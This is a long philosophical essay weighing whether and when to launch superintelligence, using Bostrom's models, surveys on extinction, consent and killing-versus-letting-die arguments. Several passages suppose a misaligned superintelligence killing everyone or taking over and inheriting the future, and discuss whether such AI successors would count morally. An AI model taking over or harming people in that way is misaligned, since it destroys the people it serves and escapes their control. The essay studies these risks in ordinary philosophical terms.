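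Two philosophers who replied in the same book were less sure. Harry Frankfurt thought that many pleasures and pursuits, such as listening to music, would keep their value. Susan Wolf suggested that people might recover from the shock and find meaning in looking after one another. Nobody has lived through this, so Scheffler's prediction is a plausible guess about human psychology. People would probably react in very different ways.

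If he is right, a world without successors is worse for its inhabitants than it first appears, and even a person-affecting view can recognize the loss because it falls on people who already exist. But the loss would have to be very large to cancel out the longer life. If having no successors halved the value of every year, 1,400 years would still be worth as much as 700 ordinary ones. Long-lived people could also finish many projects that now take several generations, including the search for the cure.

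A failed AI launch that killed everyone without warning could be worse for a cancer researcher than dying alone in a car crash, even though nobody would have time to despair. After the crash, her colleagues could continue her work, and the patients she hoped to help might eventually be cured. As Nagel argued about death, something can be a misfortune even if nobody is around to notice it.

### The value of humanity itself

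Johann Frick defends the procreation asymmetry but still thinks people have strong reasons to prevent extinction. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He points to human capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science. Someone who loves the Welsh language may want it to survive without thinking its survival would benefit children who might never be born, and people can care about humanity's survival in the same way.

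This is a reason for humanity to continue, but not for it to be as large as possible. A billion people could keep humanity going about as well as ten billion, so Frick can want humanity to survive without telling any couple to have another child. On his view, a world without successors is worse than one in which some people have children, even if those children make nobody else happier. His account gives no figure for how many existing lives it would be worth risking to protect humanity, and one would need that figure to choose a launch date.

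Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman argues that from an impersonal and timeless point of view, it is hard to see why it should matter when this happens, particularly if it does not matter how many people ever live. He also rejects the idea that human history has a natural shape, like a story's, which an early end would spoil.

A friend's death at 30 is worse than her death at 80, even though she would die eventually either way, and one might say the same of humanity's extinction. The comparison is imperfect, because the friend loses fifty years of her own life, while humanity is not a person who wants to go on living. Frick could still say that something valuable is worth keeping for longer, as a cathedral is, even though it will eventually fall. Lenman's argument seriously challenges the claim that a longer history is automatically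 better, but it has little force against someone who thinks that more happy lives make the world better.

Lenman still thinks the living have reasons to care about extinction, and that these come from their own place in history. They have children, traditions and unfinished work, and they do not want everything to end with them. This view puts him closer to Scheffler than to Parfit.

### What existing people want for humanity

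In 2026 Jan Kulveit, who researches AI alignment, made the related objection that Bostrom's paper measured the interests of living people only in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit compared the paper's approach to letting a social planner decide on an operation without asking what the patient wanted.

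Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought AI might help people understand the world, since most already use machines they don't understand. He also said he was not taking the decision away from the patient, who could use an analysis of the options when making it. He said the wish that the world should not end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had left for later, which he told forum readers "might never get done".

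This does not fully answer Kulveit. If a living grandmother wants humanity to continue, a person-affecting view that gives weight to what people want should count her preference, even if it gives no weight to people who may never be born. Bostrom's models could omit this preference for simplicity, but they would then not cover everything that matters to existing people.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the objection more strongly. He compared the paper's moral standard to that of someone who would kill anybody in their way, and argued that existing people do care about the future of humanity. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Habryka was confident that a politician who had to imagine everyone becoming infertile but living happily until death would call it a catastrophe.

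He added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now. That is not quite fair to Bostrom, because under his simplest model such a gamble is not worth taking if the chance of success is below about 3%. But under the same model, a medieval king would have been justified in gambling on a 10% chance of making all his contemporaries live for 1,400 years, even though the gamble would probably have prevented everyone born since from existing. The model gives no weight to that loss.

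Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on storing nuclear waste or limiting climate change, and leave heavy debts to future citizens. He said their behaviour fits concern for existing citizens better than impartial concern for everyone who might ever live, though he did not claim that any government follows a single moral theory. Habryka replied that he was not claiming that people are impartial. People can care less about the future than about the present and still be far from indifferent to extinction.

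Barnett, who opposes a pause in AI development, doubted that people care strongly about humanity's future. He pointed to falling birth rates, to how little people save for the distant future, and to voters who say they worry about the climate but want cheap fossil fuels. He accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but thought it would have to be very strong to outweigh their concern about getting Alzheimer's disease or their parents dying.

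Birth rates are poor evidence that people put present comforts ahead of humanity's survival. Someone who has no children may still want other people to have them, and would probably be horrified if every maternity ward in the world closed. Climate policy is better evidence that people often put present comforts first, but it concerns damage that most voters expect humanity to survive.

How much this concern affects the launch decision depends on how much people value living for centuries. Someone might value humanity's survival as much as the rest of her ordinary lifespan. If humanity survives as long as nobody launches superintelligence, her concern lowers the highest risk she would accept only from 97% to 94% in Bostrom's simplest model, which supports Barnett. If she also discounts future years at 3% a year, as in some of Bostrom's other models, the same concern lowers the limit from 44%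 to 28%. Much less concern for humanity is therefore enough to make people considerably more cautious if they place little value on the later centuries of a very long life.

### What people say about extinction

Philosophers had often cited Parfit's prediction about what most people think, but nobody had tested it, according to Schubert, Caviola and Faber in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Practical Ethics, 2019). They reported experiments with 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 Oxford students and 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk. They recruited the last group partly through an effective altruism newsletter.

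The researchers replaced Parfit's nuclear wars with unspecified catastrophes, and reduced the deaths in the smaller one from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, as expected, then said whether the difference between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted people who chose the difference between the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

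Different participants saw different versions of the question. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and a fourth described that future as a utopia without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share of participants giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

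| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about the public and, by a smaller margin, about the students. The American and student samples were replications, and both again showed the large increase in the utopia version. The increase in the American sterility version was small and might be due to chance. The figures for people focused on existential risk come from only 65 answers, but those people differed so much from everyone else that the small sample matters little.

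Schubert and colleagues think people given the plain version focused on the victims and neglected the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterility versions made the immediate harm less vivid, and more people found extinction uniquely bad. The sterility version comes closest to the world without successors, but it doesn't fully separate any further loss from harm to living people, since those who want children would suffer if they couldn't have them.

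The utopia version described a wonderful future and also stated that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, whereas the reminder stated only that it could. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from confidence about recovery rather than the quality of the lives that would follow.

Respondents also had to value humanity's future very highly to count as finding extinction uniquely bad. At today's population, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. Someone who thought losing humanity's future was as bad as another four billion deaths would still judge the first 6.4 billion deaths to be a greater loss than the step from there to extinction. Barnett cited the study against Habryka, but it shows only that most people do not think the future outweighs several billion deaths, and they could still care about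 the future a great deal.

Matthew Warren, who edits a research digest for the British Psychological Society, reported the results as a sign that cognitive biases might partly explain why people do so little about extinction. There is some support for this, since participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. But a person can think carefully about the long-term future and still care more about the victims. No version included a reminder that people who never exist cannot miss anything, and such a reminder might have moved participants' answers the other way.

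Later surveys asked about extinction more directly, without repeating Parfit's comparison. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 66% to 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Another 7% to 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither. People considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought it bad even without suffering, which fits a further-loss view better than an equivalence view.

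When American participants rated a list of possible reasons, three of the strongest were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first is close to Parfit's argument from achievement, and the third to the concern for victims that Finneron-Burns defends. Most people do not seem to feel they must choose between these reasons.

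When asked about extinction alone, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the highest priority.

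## How the answer changes when future people count

Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it involves still has to decide how much worse it is and how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid it. Bostrom tried to answer both questions more than twenty years before he wrote about launching superintelligence for the benefit of people alive today.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people the unused energy of stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If people could live as minds running on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second. Bostrom reached the higher figure by dividing the computing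 power a star's energy might supply (10^42 operations a second) by his estimate for a human brain (10^17).

These numbers are a weaker argument for haste than they seem, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses at most about a billionth of what humanity could achieve. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay. Bostrom therefore concluded that utilitarians should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He defined existential risk as the risk of anything that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

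The longest delay worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If humanity would die out in 10,000 years whatever anyone did, that delay would be only a century.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title to mean the value lost through delay. People who cite the phrase usually mean the value lost through extinction, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages. The two meanings support opposite policies, so readers who see the phrase in an argument about AI have to check which one the writer means.

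In the last part of his essay, Bostrom asks what follows if only particular people's interests count, and not the number of happy lives. If nobody now alive would live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Bostrom put that on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought nobody could be confident enough about future technology to put the chance of living that long below 1%, and the benefit to those who did might be enormous. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and would care more about speed than other utilitarians do. His 2026 paper makes this comparison with numbers, so it is less of a reversal than some readers thought.

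### A worked comparison

Neither of Bostrom's papers puts the living and future people into one calculation. The following illustration does so, using the mortality hazards from his 2026 models. Suppose there are 8.2 billion people, and superintelligence can be launched now with a 20% risk of killing everyone or in 50 years with a 5% risk. The life expectancy of someone now alive is

- launch now: 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years
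- launch in 50 years: 40 × (1 − e^(−50/40)) + e^(−50/40) × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 410 years.

People alive today do far better if the launch happens now, because under these hazards only 29% of them would survive the wait. By waiting, they would lose an average of 710 years of life each, or about 5.8 trillion years across all 8.2 billion people.

Waiting raises the chance that there will be any later generations from 80% to 95%. Let F be the number of good years that future people would live after a successful launch, and let w be the weight each of those years gets compared with a year for someone now alive. Waiting is better overall if

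0.15 × w × F > 5.8 trillion,

which means that w × F has to exceed about 39 trillion years. At full weight, that is 390 billion lives of a hundred years each, a little over three times the number of people who have ever been born. A population of today's size would live that many years in about 4,700 years, roughly the age of the Great Pyramid.

| Size of the future | Good years of life | Lowest weight at which waiting is better |
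|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion people for 1,000 years | 8.2 trillion | None: launching now is better even at full weight |
| 8.2 billion people for 10,000 years | 82 trillion | About a half |
| 8.2 billion people for a million years | 8.2 quadrillion | 1 in 210 |
| 8.2 billion people for a billion years | 8.2 quintillion | 1 in 210,000 |
| Bostrom's 10^23 biological people for a single century | 10^25 | 1 in 260 billion |

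Someone who expects humanity to last a million years can therefore care 200 times as much about the living as about future people and still prefer to wait. In the first row, where humanity lasts a thousand years, even a strict impersonal utilitarian should launch now, because the living would lose more by waiting than later generations would gain.

The answer depends as much on the size of that loss as on the size of the future. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, people alive today could expect to live 48 more years if it were launched now and 45 if it were delayed. Waiting would then be better if future people would live more than 170 billion years in total, which a population of today's size would do in 21 years. Assuming a constant hazard also exaggerates the loss from waiting, because it puts too many deaths in the near future. If half of the people now alive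 would still be alive in 50 years, and the average person would live through 38 of those years, the threshold would fall from 39 trillion years to about 23 trillion.

A constant discount rate would have the opposite effect. At 3% a year, a year of life a thousand years from now counts for about a ten-trillionth as much as a year today, and a population of constant size that lasts forever counts for only about as much as 33 years of that population at today's value. Many economists discount future income, partly because later generations will probably be richer. The claim that someone's pain matters less because she was born later is harder to defend. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject such discounting, though he thinks his conclusion could still hold with a small discount rate.

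### Delay or abstention

The impersonal view gives a strong reason to postpone a dangerous launch but little reason to give up on superintelligence for good. Suppose success would make the future k times as large as it would be without superintelligence. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk of extinction worth taking is 1 − 1/k, by the same reasoning as for a longer life. For a future ten times as large, the limit is 90%. If humanity could never settle other galaxies without superintelligence, k might be in the trillions, and someone who gives future people full weight should accept almost any risk rather than never launch. The impersonal view can therefore allow more risk than Bostrom's calculation for the living, which set the limit at 97%.

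The answer favors caution only when people can delay launching superintelligence, because a later launch would still bring nearly all of the larger future at a lower risk. If humanity could eventually achieve the same things without superintelligence, k would be close to 1 and even a small risk would be too high.

In 2014, Bostrom wanted AI to be delayed slightly but eventually built. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, he said he would like AI to arrive a little later than it probably would by default. He also hoped the leading developer would be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it could slow down at the end and take more precautions. But he listed superintelligence among the things one would want in a utopia. A permanent ban might even count as an existential catastrophe by his definition, since it could drastically limit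 what humanity ever achieved.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, so on the impersonal view, much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about how long to wait and whether the wait would end.

Whether future people count can determine whether building advanced AI or forgoing it costs more lives. In the worked example, a 50-year pause raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 95%. If there is a chance q that the pause never ends, the chance of success becomes 95% × (1 − q), which is below 80% when q is more than about 16%. For someone who thinks nearly all the value of the future depends on superintelligence, a pause with a one-in-five chance of becoming permanent would therefore be worse than launching today. If superintelligence would only double the future's value, the pause would be worth it at any q below a third, because people would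 still have a decent future if the pause never ended.

### Other ways to go extinct

So far the example has assumed that only AI could end humanity. Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Damon Binder that adds the danger of waiting in a world with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In the model, humanity has a constant yearly chance d of going extinct until it launches superintelligence. A successful launch would protect humanity from then on. The risk of the launch itself, p, falls at a continuous rate r.

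If people wait a little longer, they lose d × (1 − p) of their chance of reaching a good future, because something else may kill them first. They gain r × p, because the launch becomes safer. They should wait until these are equal, which happens when the risk has fallen to

p = d/(d + r).

This rule is the same as the one for people now alive, except that Binder uses the yearly chance that humanity dies out where Bostrom uses the yearly chance that a person dies, 2.5%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. The table gives the best launch dates for someone who cares only about whether humanity has a long future.

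| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Launch once the risk is at most | Wait | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) suggest that the middle row is the most realistic. His figures, which he offered as rough guesses, put the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 9% over the next century, or roughly 0.1% a year. Most of that total comes from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers.

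In the worked comparison, a background risk of 0.1% a year weakens the case for waiting but doesn't overturn it. Humanity would have a 95% chance of reaching the later launch and a 95% chance of surviving it, or about 90% overall, compared with 80% for launching now. To outweigh the losses of the living, future people would need to live 56 trillion years in total, up from 39 trillion without the background risk. If that risk were above about 0.34% a year, waiting would make a long future less likely, and launching now would be better whether or not future people count.

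Binder's model implies that if safety research achieves nothing, people should launch advanced AI at once, however bad the odds, because a constant yearly risk from other dangers will eventually kill everyone. This conclusion depends heavily on the risk staying constant. Better vaccines and arms-control treaties could reduce it, and a civilization that had spread to several planets would be much harder to destroy.

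*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that work on other risks could let humanity safely delay superintelligence if alignment needed more time. Preserving international peace is therefore useful whether or not a pause is wise.

Bostrom also argued in a 2014 talk that if humanity is going to face both superintelligence and weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, it is better to face superintelligence first. A successful superintelligence could protect people from those weapons, but nanotechnology could not protect them from a misaligned superintelligence. The same reasoning could apply to engineered pandemics.

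Binder noticed that safety research could backfire if the person in charge of the launch cared mainly about surviving. A government that estimated its own chance of being destroyed at 1% a year would accept a launch risk of almost 9%. If a new technique reduced the risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch immediately instead of waiting and perhaps agreeing with other countries to wait much longer.

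### Whether progress brings the end closer

Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay assumes that humanity will end at a fixed time, such as when the last usable stars die. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also makes humanity end sooner.

Suppose life improves steadily for ten centuries, from a quality of 1 in the first century to 10 in the tenth, and then humanity dies out. The total is 55. If people could skip a century of progress and start at 2, and extinction still came on the same date, they would have ten centuries at qualities from 2 to 11, for a total of 65. They would have swapped the worst century for a new best one. But if extinction came from a technology that people were bound to invent at the end of the century with a quality of 10, skipping ahead would bring extinction forward too. They would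 have only nine centuries, at qualities from 2 to 10, for a total of 54.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and Ord thinks this undermines the general argument for speeding up progress. He suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. That distinction is hard to apply to superintelligence, which might bring humanity's end forward or prevent it. But his argument still weakens the claim that every year of delay wastes a year of the best possible future. If the danger comes from reaching a certain technology too soon, future people may lose nothing if it arrives a year later.

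### Doubts about enormous futures

The two estimates of lost lives in "Astronomical Waste" differ by a factor of 10^16. Bostrom says the exact numbers do not matter as long as they are huge, which is fair for his argument. The worked comparison assumes only that humanity could live on one planet for another 4,700 years, not that it could settle galaxies.

People who want to delay AI for the sake of future generations have to believe that humanity would be much safer after the launch than it is now. If the yearly risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% afterwards, humanity would last only another 1,000 years on average, and a population of today's size would live a total of 8.2 trillion years in that time. This is well short of 39 trillion, so launching now would be better even if future people counted fully. The risk would have to fall to about 0.02% a year before waiting was better. The philosopher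 David Thorstad has argued more generally that the more dangerous we expect the future to be, the less we gain by surviving any single danger.

Another objection is that enormous futures give tiny probabilities too much weight. If the future holds 10^25 years of life, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 10 trillion years. That is about 30 times as many years as everyone now alive could expect in total without superintelligence. On a strict calculation, it would therefore be right to sacrifice all of them for that reduction, provided that others survived to have descendants, but most people would reject the calculation rather than accept this conclusion.

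The less a delay improves safety, the more the case for waiting depends on speculation about the distant future. If a delay reduced the risk by 15 percentage points, the case for it would not depend on such speculation. But if 50 years of research reduced the risk only from 20% to 19.9%, a population of today's size would have to last about 770,000 years for waiting to be better.

Person-affecting views can also let a small probability of a vast benefit outweigh everything else. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years could justify moving quickly. In that argument, the benefit went to people who already existed rather than to future people.

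Some effects of a delay would also fade. Most laws, companies and alliances have little effect after a thousand years, and a safety measure that improved the launch might make no difference to life in the year 5000. Extinction is the clearest exception, because it cannot be undone. This is one reason people who care about the distant future have focused on preventing it. In his 2014 talk, Bostrom recommended maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome, a rule he calls "maxipok". He said this rule of thumb could go wrong, for example if a slightly higher risk of extinction would prevent something even worse.

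*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule is too narrow, because people can affect the quality of the long-term future as well as whether it happens. Focusing only on existential risk would make sense if all likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but many may fall in between. A pause could leave the world with wiser institutions or with a permanent surveillance state. In the worked comparison, if the pause made every later life 20% less good, the expected value of the future would be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76% of the best case. Launching now would give 80%, so the pause would lower the expected value even though it made humanity safer.

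Bostrom worries that such calculations keep changing direction. He imagines a secretary in a university's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. For the distant future, the list's main effect might be to make AI arrive sooner, and so make the world slightly worse. One more consideration could reverse that verdict, and another could reverse it again. He suggests that people who notice this should avoid hasty actions they cannot undo, and should change their plans less than each new argument seems to require. A launch that might kill everyone is about as hard to undo as any action could be, but a pause that might become permanent is nearly as hard to undo.

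### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Whether future people should count is unresolved, so many of us will be unsure how much weight to give them. If someone simply follows whichever view seems more likely, a drop from 51% to 49% confidence in that view would change their choice of launch date by decades.

One could instead weight each view's verdict by the probability that it is correct. In the worked comparison, a 10% probability that the impersonal view is right gives it a weight of 10%, so waiting would be better if future people were going to live more than 390 trillion years in total. A problem with this method is that the view with the most at stake tends to decide the result. If humanity could last a billion years at its present size, a probability of one in 210,000 that the impersonal view is right would be enough to make waiting better, and the views one considers far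 more likely would have no influence.

Bostrom's "moral parliament" is meant to prevent this. Each moral theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability of being right, and the delegates discuss, bargain and decide. A theory with 1% of the seats can't determine the result just because it counts more lives. Bostrom describes the parliament as a metaphor and doesn't claim it is exactly the right method.

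Delegates who disagreed about superintelligence would have plenty to bargain over. The table shows the case in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with a background extinction risk of 0.1%. The first row gives the best date for people alive now, and the last row gives the best date for a long future.

| Launch after | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance of a long future |
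|---|---|---|
| 9.4 years | 910 years | 81% |
| 15 years | 876 years | 88% |
| 20 years | 813 years | 92% |
| 37.7 years | 565 years | 95% |

If the delegates agreed to wait 15 years, those for the living would give up less than 4% of life expectancy, and those for future people would get about half of the improvement they wanted. Either side would be foolish to insist on its favourite date, because shifting the date the last few years toward it would do little good on that side's own view and a great deal of harm on the other's.

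The delegates could also trade across issues. Those representing the living might accept a longer pause in return for much more spending on treatments for ageing, which would let more people survive the wait. Those representing future people would not object, because this spending would not make the launch more dangerous.

However, the parliament provides no way to set the probabilities. Somebody who gives the impersonal view 5% of the seats and somebody who gives it 60% will reach different compromises, and neither can prove the other wrong. It is also unclear what would happen if the delegates failed to agree. The delegates for the living would have a stronger bargaining position if the default were an immediate launch than if it were an indefinite pause.

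### Whether AI successors would count

All these calculations treat a failed launch as the end of everything valuable. But a superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization of its own. If its members had lives worth living, someone who holds the impersonal view would need a reason not to count them as future people.

Matthew Barnett thinks future AIs might count too. He points out in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that utilitarians care about anything that is conscious or has preferences, depending on the version, and that neither requires a human body. An asteroid that sterilized the Earth would prevent all future happiness, whereas an AI takeover might only change who was happy. In Barnett's opinion, the usual argument for delaying AI is persuasive because it treats a takeover like the asteroid, but it really depends on a preference for the human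 species. He compares AI replacing humanity to each generation dying and leaving the world to people who did not exist before.

He thinks extinction would be a disaster for everyone alive at the time, and that this makes their interests matter most. That view leads back to his case against a pause.

The comparison with generations leaves out that children do not usually kill their parents to take their place. But it does raise a difficulty for anyone who relies on Bostrom's largest estimate, because the 10^29 lives per second in that estimate are computer-run minds. Someone who counts those minds as future people cannot exclude AIs merely because they are made of silicon.

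In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they do care about non-human minds but expect a rushed superintelligence to leave hardly any. They think it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other conscious beings who were enjoying themselves. Soares describes an AI that takes apart the stars to stage endless, complicated puppet shows in which no two puppets ever speak the same words, but nobody is watching and the shows do no one any good.

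They add that a superintelligence with no regard for other minds could also prevent alien civilizations from developing. Someone who wants the universe to contain many strange kinds of life should therefore be especially unwilling to give all of it to the first powerful system anyone builds.

Barnett responds to this sort of argument by saying that nobody has much evidence about what AIs would value. Their civilization could be better or worse than ours, and he thinks assuming it would be worse is a bias. But not knowing which would be better doesn't make their expected values equal. Suppose we expect the future AIs would build to be worth a fraction a of a human one, after allowing for the chance that AIs feel nothing. Waiting then protects only the difference, so the threshold in the worked comparison rises from 39 trillion years to 39 trillion/(1 − a) years.

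| Expected value of an AI future, compared with a human one | Years of future life needed for waiting to be better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 trillion |
| Half | 78 trillion |
| 90% | 390 trillion |
| The same | No number is enough |

For someone who expects humanity to last millions of years, Barnett's argument makes little difference unless *a* is extremely close to 1. If a conscious AI civilization would be exactly as good as a human one, an even chance that AIs are conscious would only double the threshold. His argument removes the case for waiting only if the possibility that AIs would be far happier or more numerous than people balances the possibility that they would feel nothing. That could be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that AIs might matter.

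A reader of Barnett's posts suggested that even someone content for AIs to take over should want time to study how to make them cooperative, honest and able to live in peace with one another. The case for waiting would then not depend on whether humans or AIs inherit the future. They could also share it, as Yudkowsky and Soares say they hope, and an aligned superintelligence could help create AI minds whose lives are worth living. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, none of these minds counts yet, because an AI that hasn't been built, like a child who hasn't been conceived, is not an existing person.

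## Who may take the risk on behalf of everyone

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against her will has assaulted her, even if the operation adds twenty years to her life. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient decides only about her own heart. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone in the hospital, including visitors and patients with sprained ankles. Even if the surgeon showed that they would live longer on average, he would still need their permission.

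Doctors sometimes treat an unconscious patient without asking, for example after a car crash, because they presume she would want to live. But if they find a card in her wallet refusing blood transfusions, they generally have to respect it, even if she will die without one. AI developers can't presume consent in this way, because most of the people they would put at risk are able to answer.

### The taxi and the bridge

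Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives while a canal bridge rises to let a ship through. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of them. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. He thinks Altman had even more reason for restraint, because nobody could reliably estimate the risk, far more lives were at stake, and the driver, unlike Altman, had asked the people he would put at risk.

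The jump is clearly not worth the risk. For someone with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death means an expected loss of about five months, in return for five minutes. But if a man in the front seat is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal, a 1% risk might be reasonable. If the risk were 30%, the driver should surely let the other passengers get out first. Nobody can get out before a launch of superintelligence, so the hardest case for the driver is one in which the passengers in the back object to the jump but the doors are locked.

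The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a precedent for taking such a risk without asking the public. Physicists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, thought it very unlikely, and went ahead. A report the following year still called further work on the question "highly desirable". The physicists could not have consulted the public without revealing the bomb. The heads of AI companies don't have that excuse, since they discuss the danger in interviews. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25%.

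### Everyone's consent, or most people's

If every person had a veto, any one person could stop superintelligence, as well as most dams, vaccines and airports. Häggström accepts this objection to requiring everyone's consent. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

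Such a vote would be hard to organize. An American election could change what the leading companies do, but the United States has only about 4% of the world's people. Billions live in countries without free elections. More than two billion people worldwide are children, who have the most years to lose.

A majority vote might not be enough to justify a launch. If 70% of people voted to launch at a 20% risk of killing everyone, they would expose some 2.5 billion others to that risk against their will. Democracies let majorities impose some risks, such as those from motorways and power stations, but they do not let a majority vote to take a minority's kidneys. Launching seems closer to taking kidneys when the people exposed want nothing from it, and closer to building a motorway when they would benefit.

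Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody seems to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a chance at a cure. Nobody has asked the families and countrymen either. This is a fair complaint against anyone who claims to speak for the sick, but it also applies to a ban, because a woman with six months to live has not agreed to wait ten years for a cure. If both a launch and a ban need everyone's consent, neither can go ahead. Requiring consent therefore helps us choose between them only once we know which one may go ahead without it.

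Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a footnote, he adds that people's stated preferences may not match their interests, for example because they misjudge how risky AI is. Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let him disown reckless conclusions. He also thinks it would be paternalistic to override people's preferences and take a 95% risk of extinction for a chance to give them longer lives.

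Bostrom can reasonably ask what would benefit people without saying who may decide for them, just as a leaflet can give an operation's survival rates without authorizing the operation. But only those who control the pace of AI can follow his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and they would be making that choice for everyone else.

### Killing and letting die

A doctor may not kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five dying patients. Cases like this one, which Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, persuade many philosophers that killing people is worse than letting them die. If they are right, there is a reason to treat not building advanced AI as the default. A company whose AI killed everyone would have killed them, though not on purpose, just as a man who released a tiger to rid his village of wolves would have killed the villagers it ate. If the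 company never built the AI, people whom it might have cured would die of cancer, but the company would not have killed them.

James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his own cousin already drowning and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. But both men want a child dead, which may hide a difference that matters when nobody has bad motives. Few people who condemn Jones would let a doctor kill a visitor to give his organs to patients who need them.

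Suppose killing does matter more, so that each year of life a launch takes away counts k times as much as each year it adds. In Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to

1,360/(1,360 + 40k),

since success adds 1,360 years to a life and failure takes away 40. The last column of the table shows what happens if success adds only 20 years.

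| Weight on years lost by killing | Highest risk if success adds 1,360 years | Highest risk if it adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.05% |

Someone who thinks killing is ten times worse than letting die could still accept a very dangerous launch of advanced AI if she expects it to add centuries to people's lives. Many philosophers would reject any such ratio. They would not let a doctor kill a visitor to save fifty patients, or even five hundred. But a rule against ever risking a death to help others would also forbid ambulances from speeding.

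The visitor also gets nothing from his own death, whereas a launch offers the benefit to the same people it endangers, like a vaccine that protects most children but kills a few. Johann Frick, in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), defends such vaccination programmes by arguing that each child has better prospects with the vaccine than without it. That argument can justify a launch to people who would welcome the gamble on superintelligence, but not to someone who only wants an ordinary life, because the launch would put her at risk without offering her anything she wants.

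### Declining to build and stopping others

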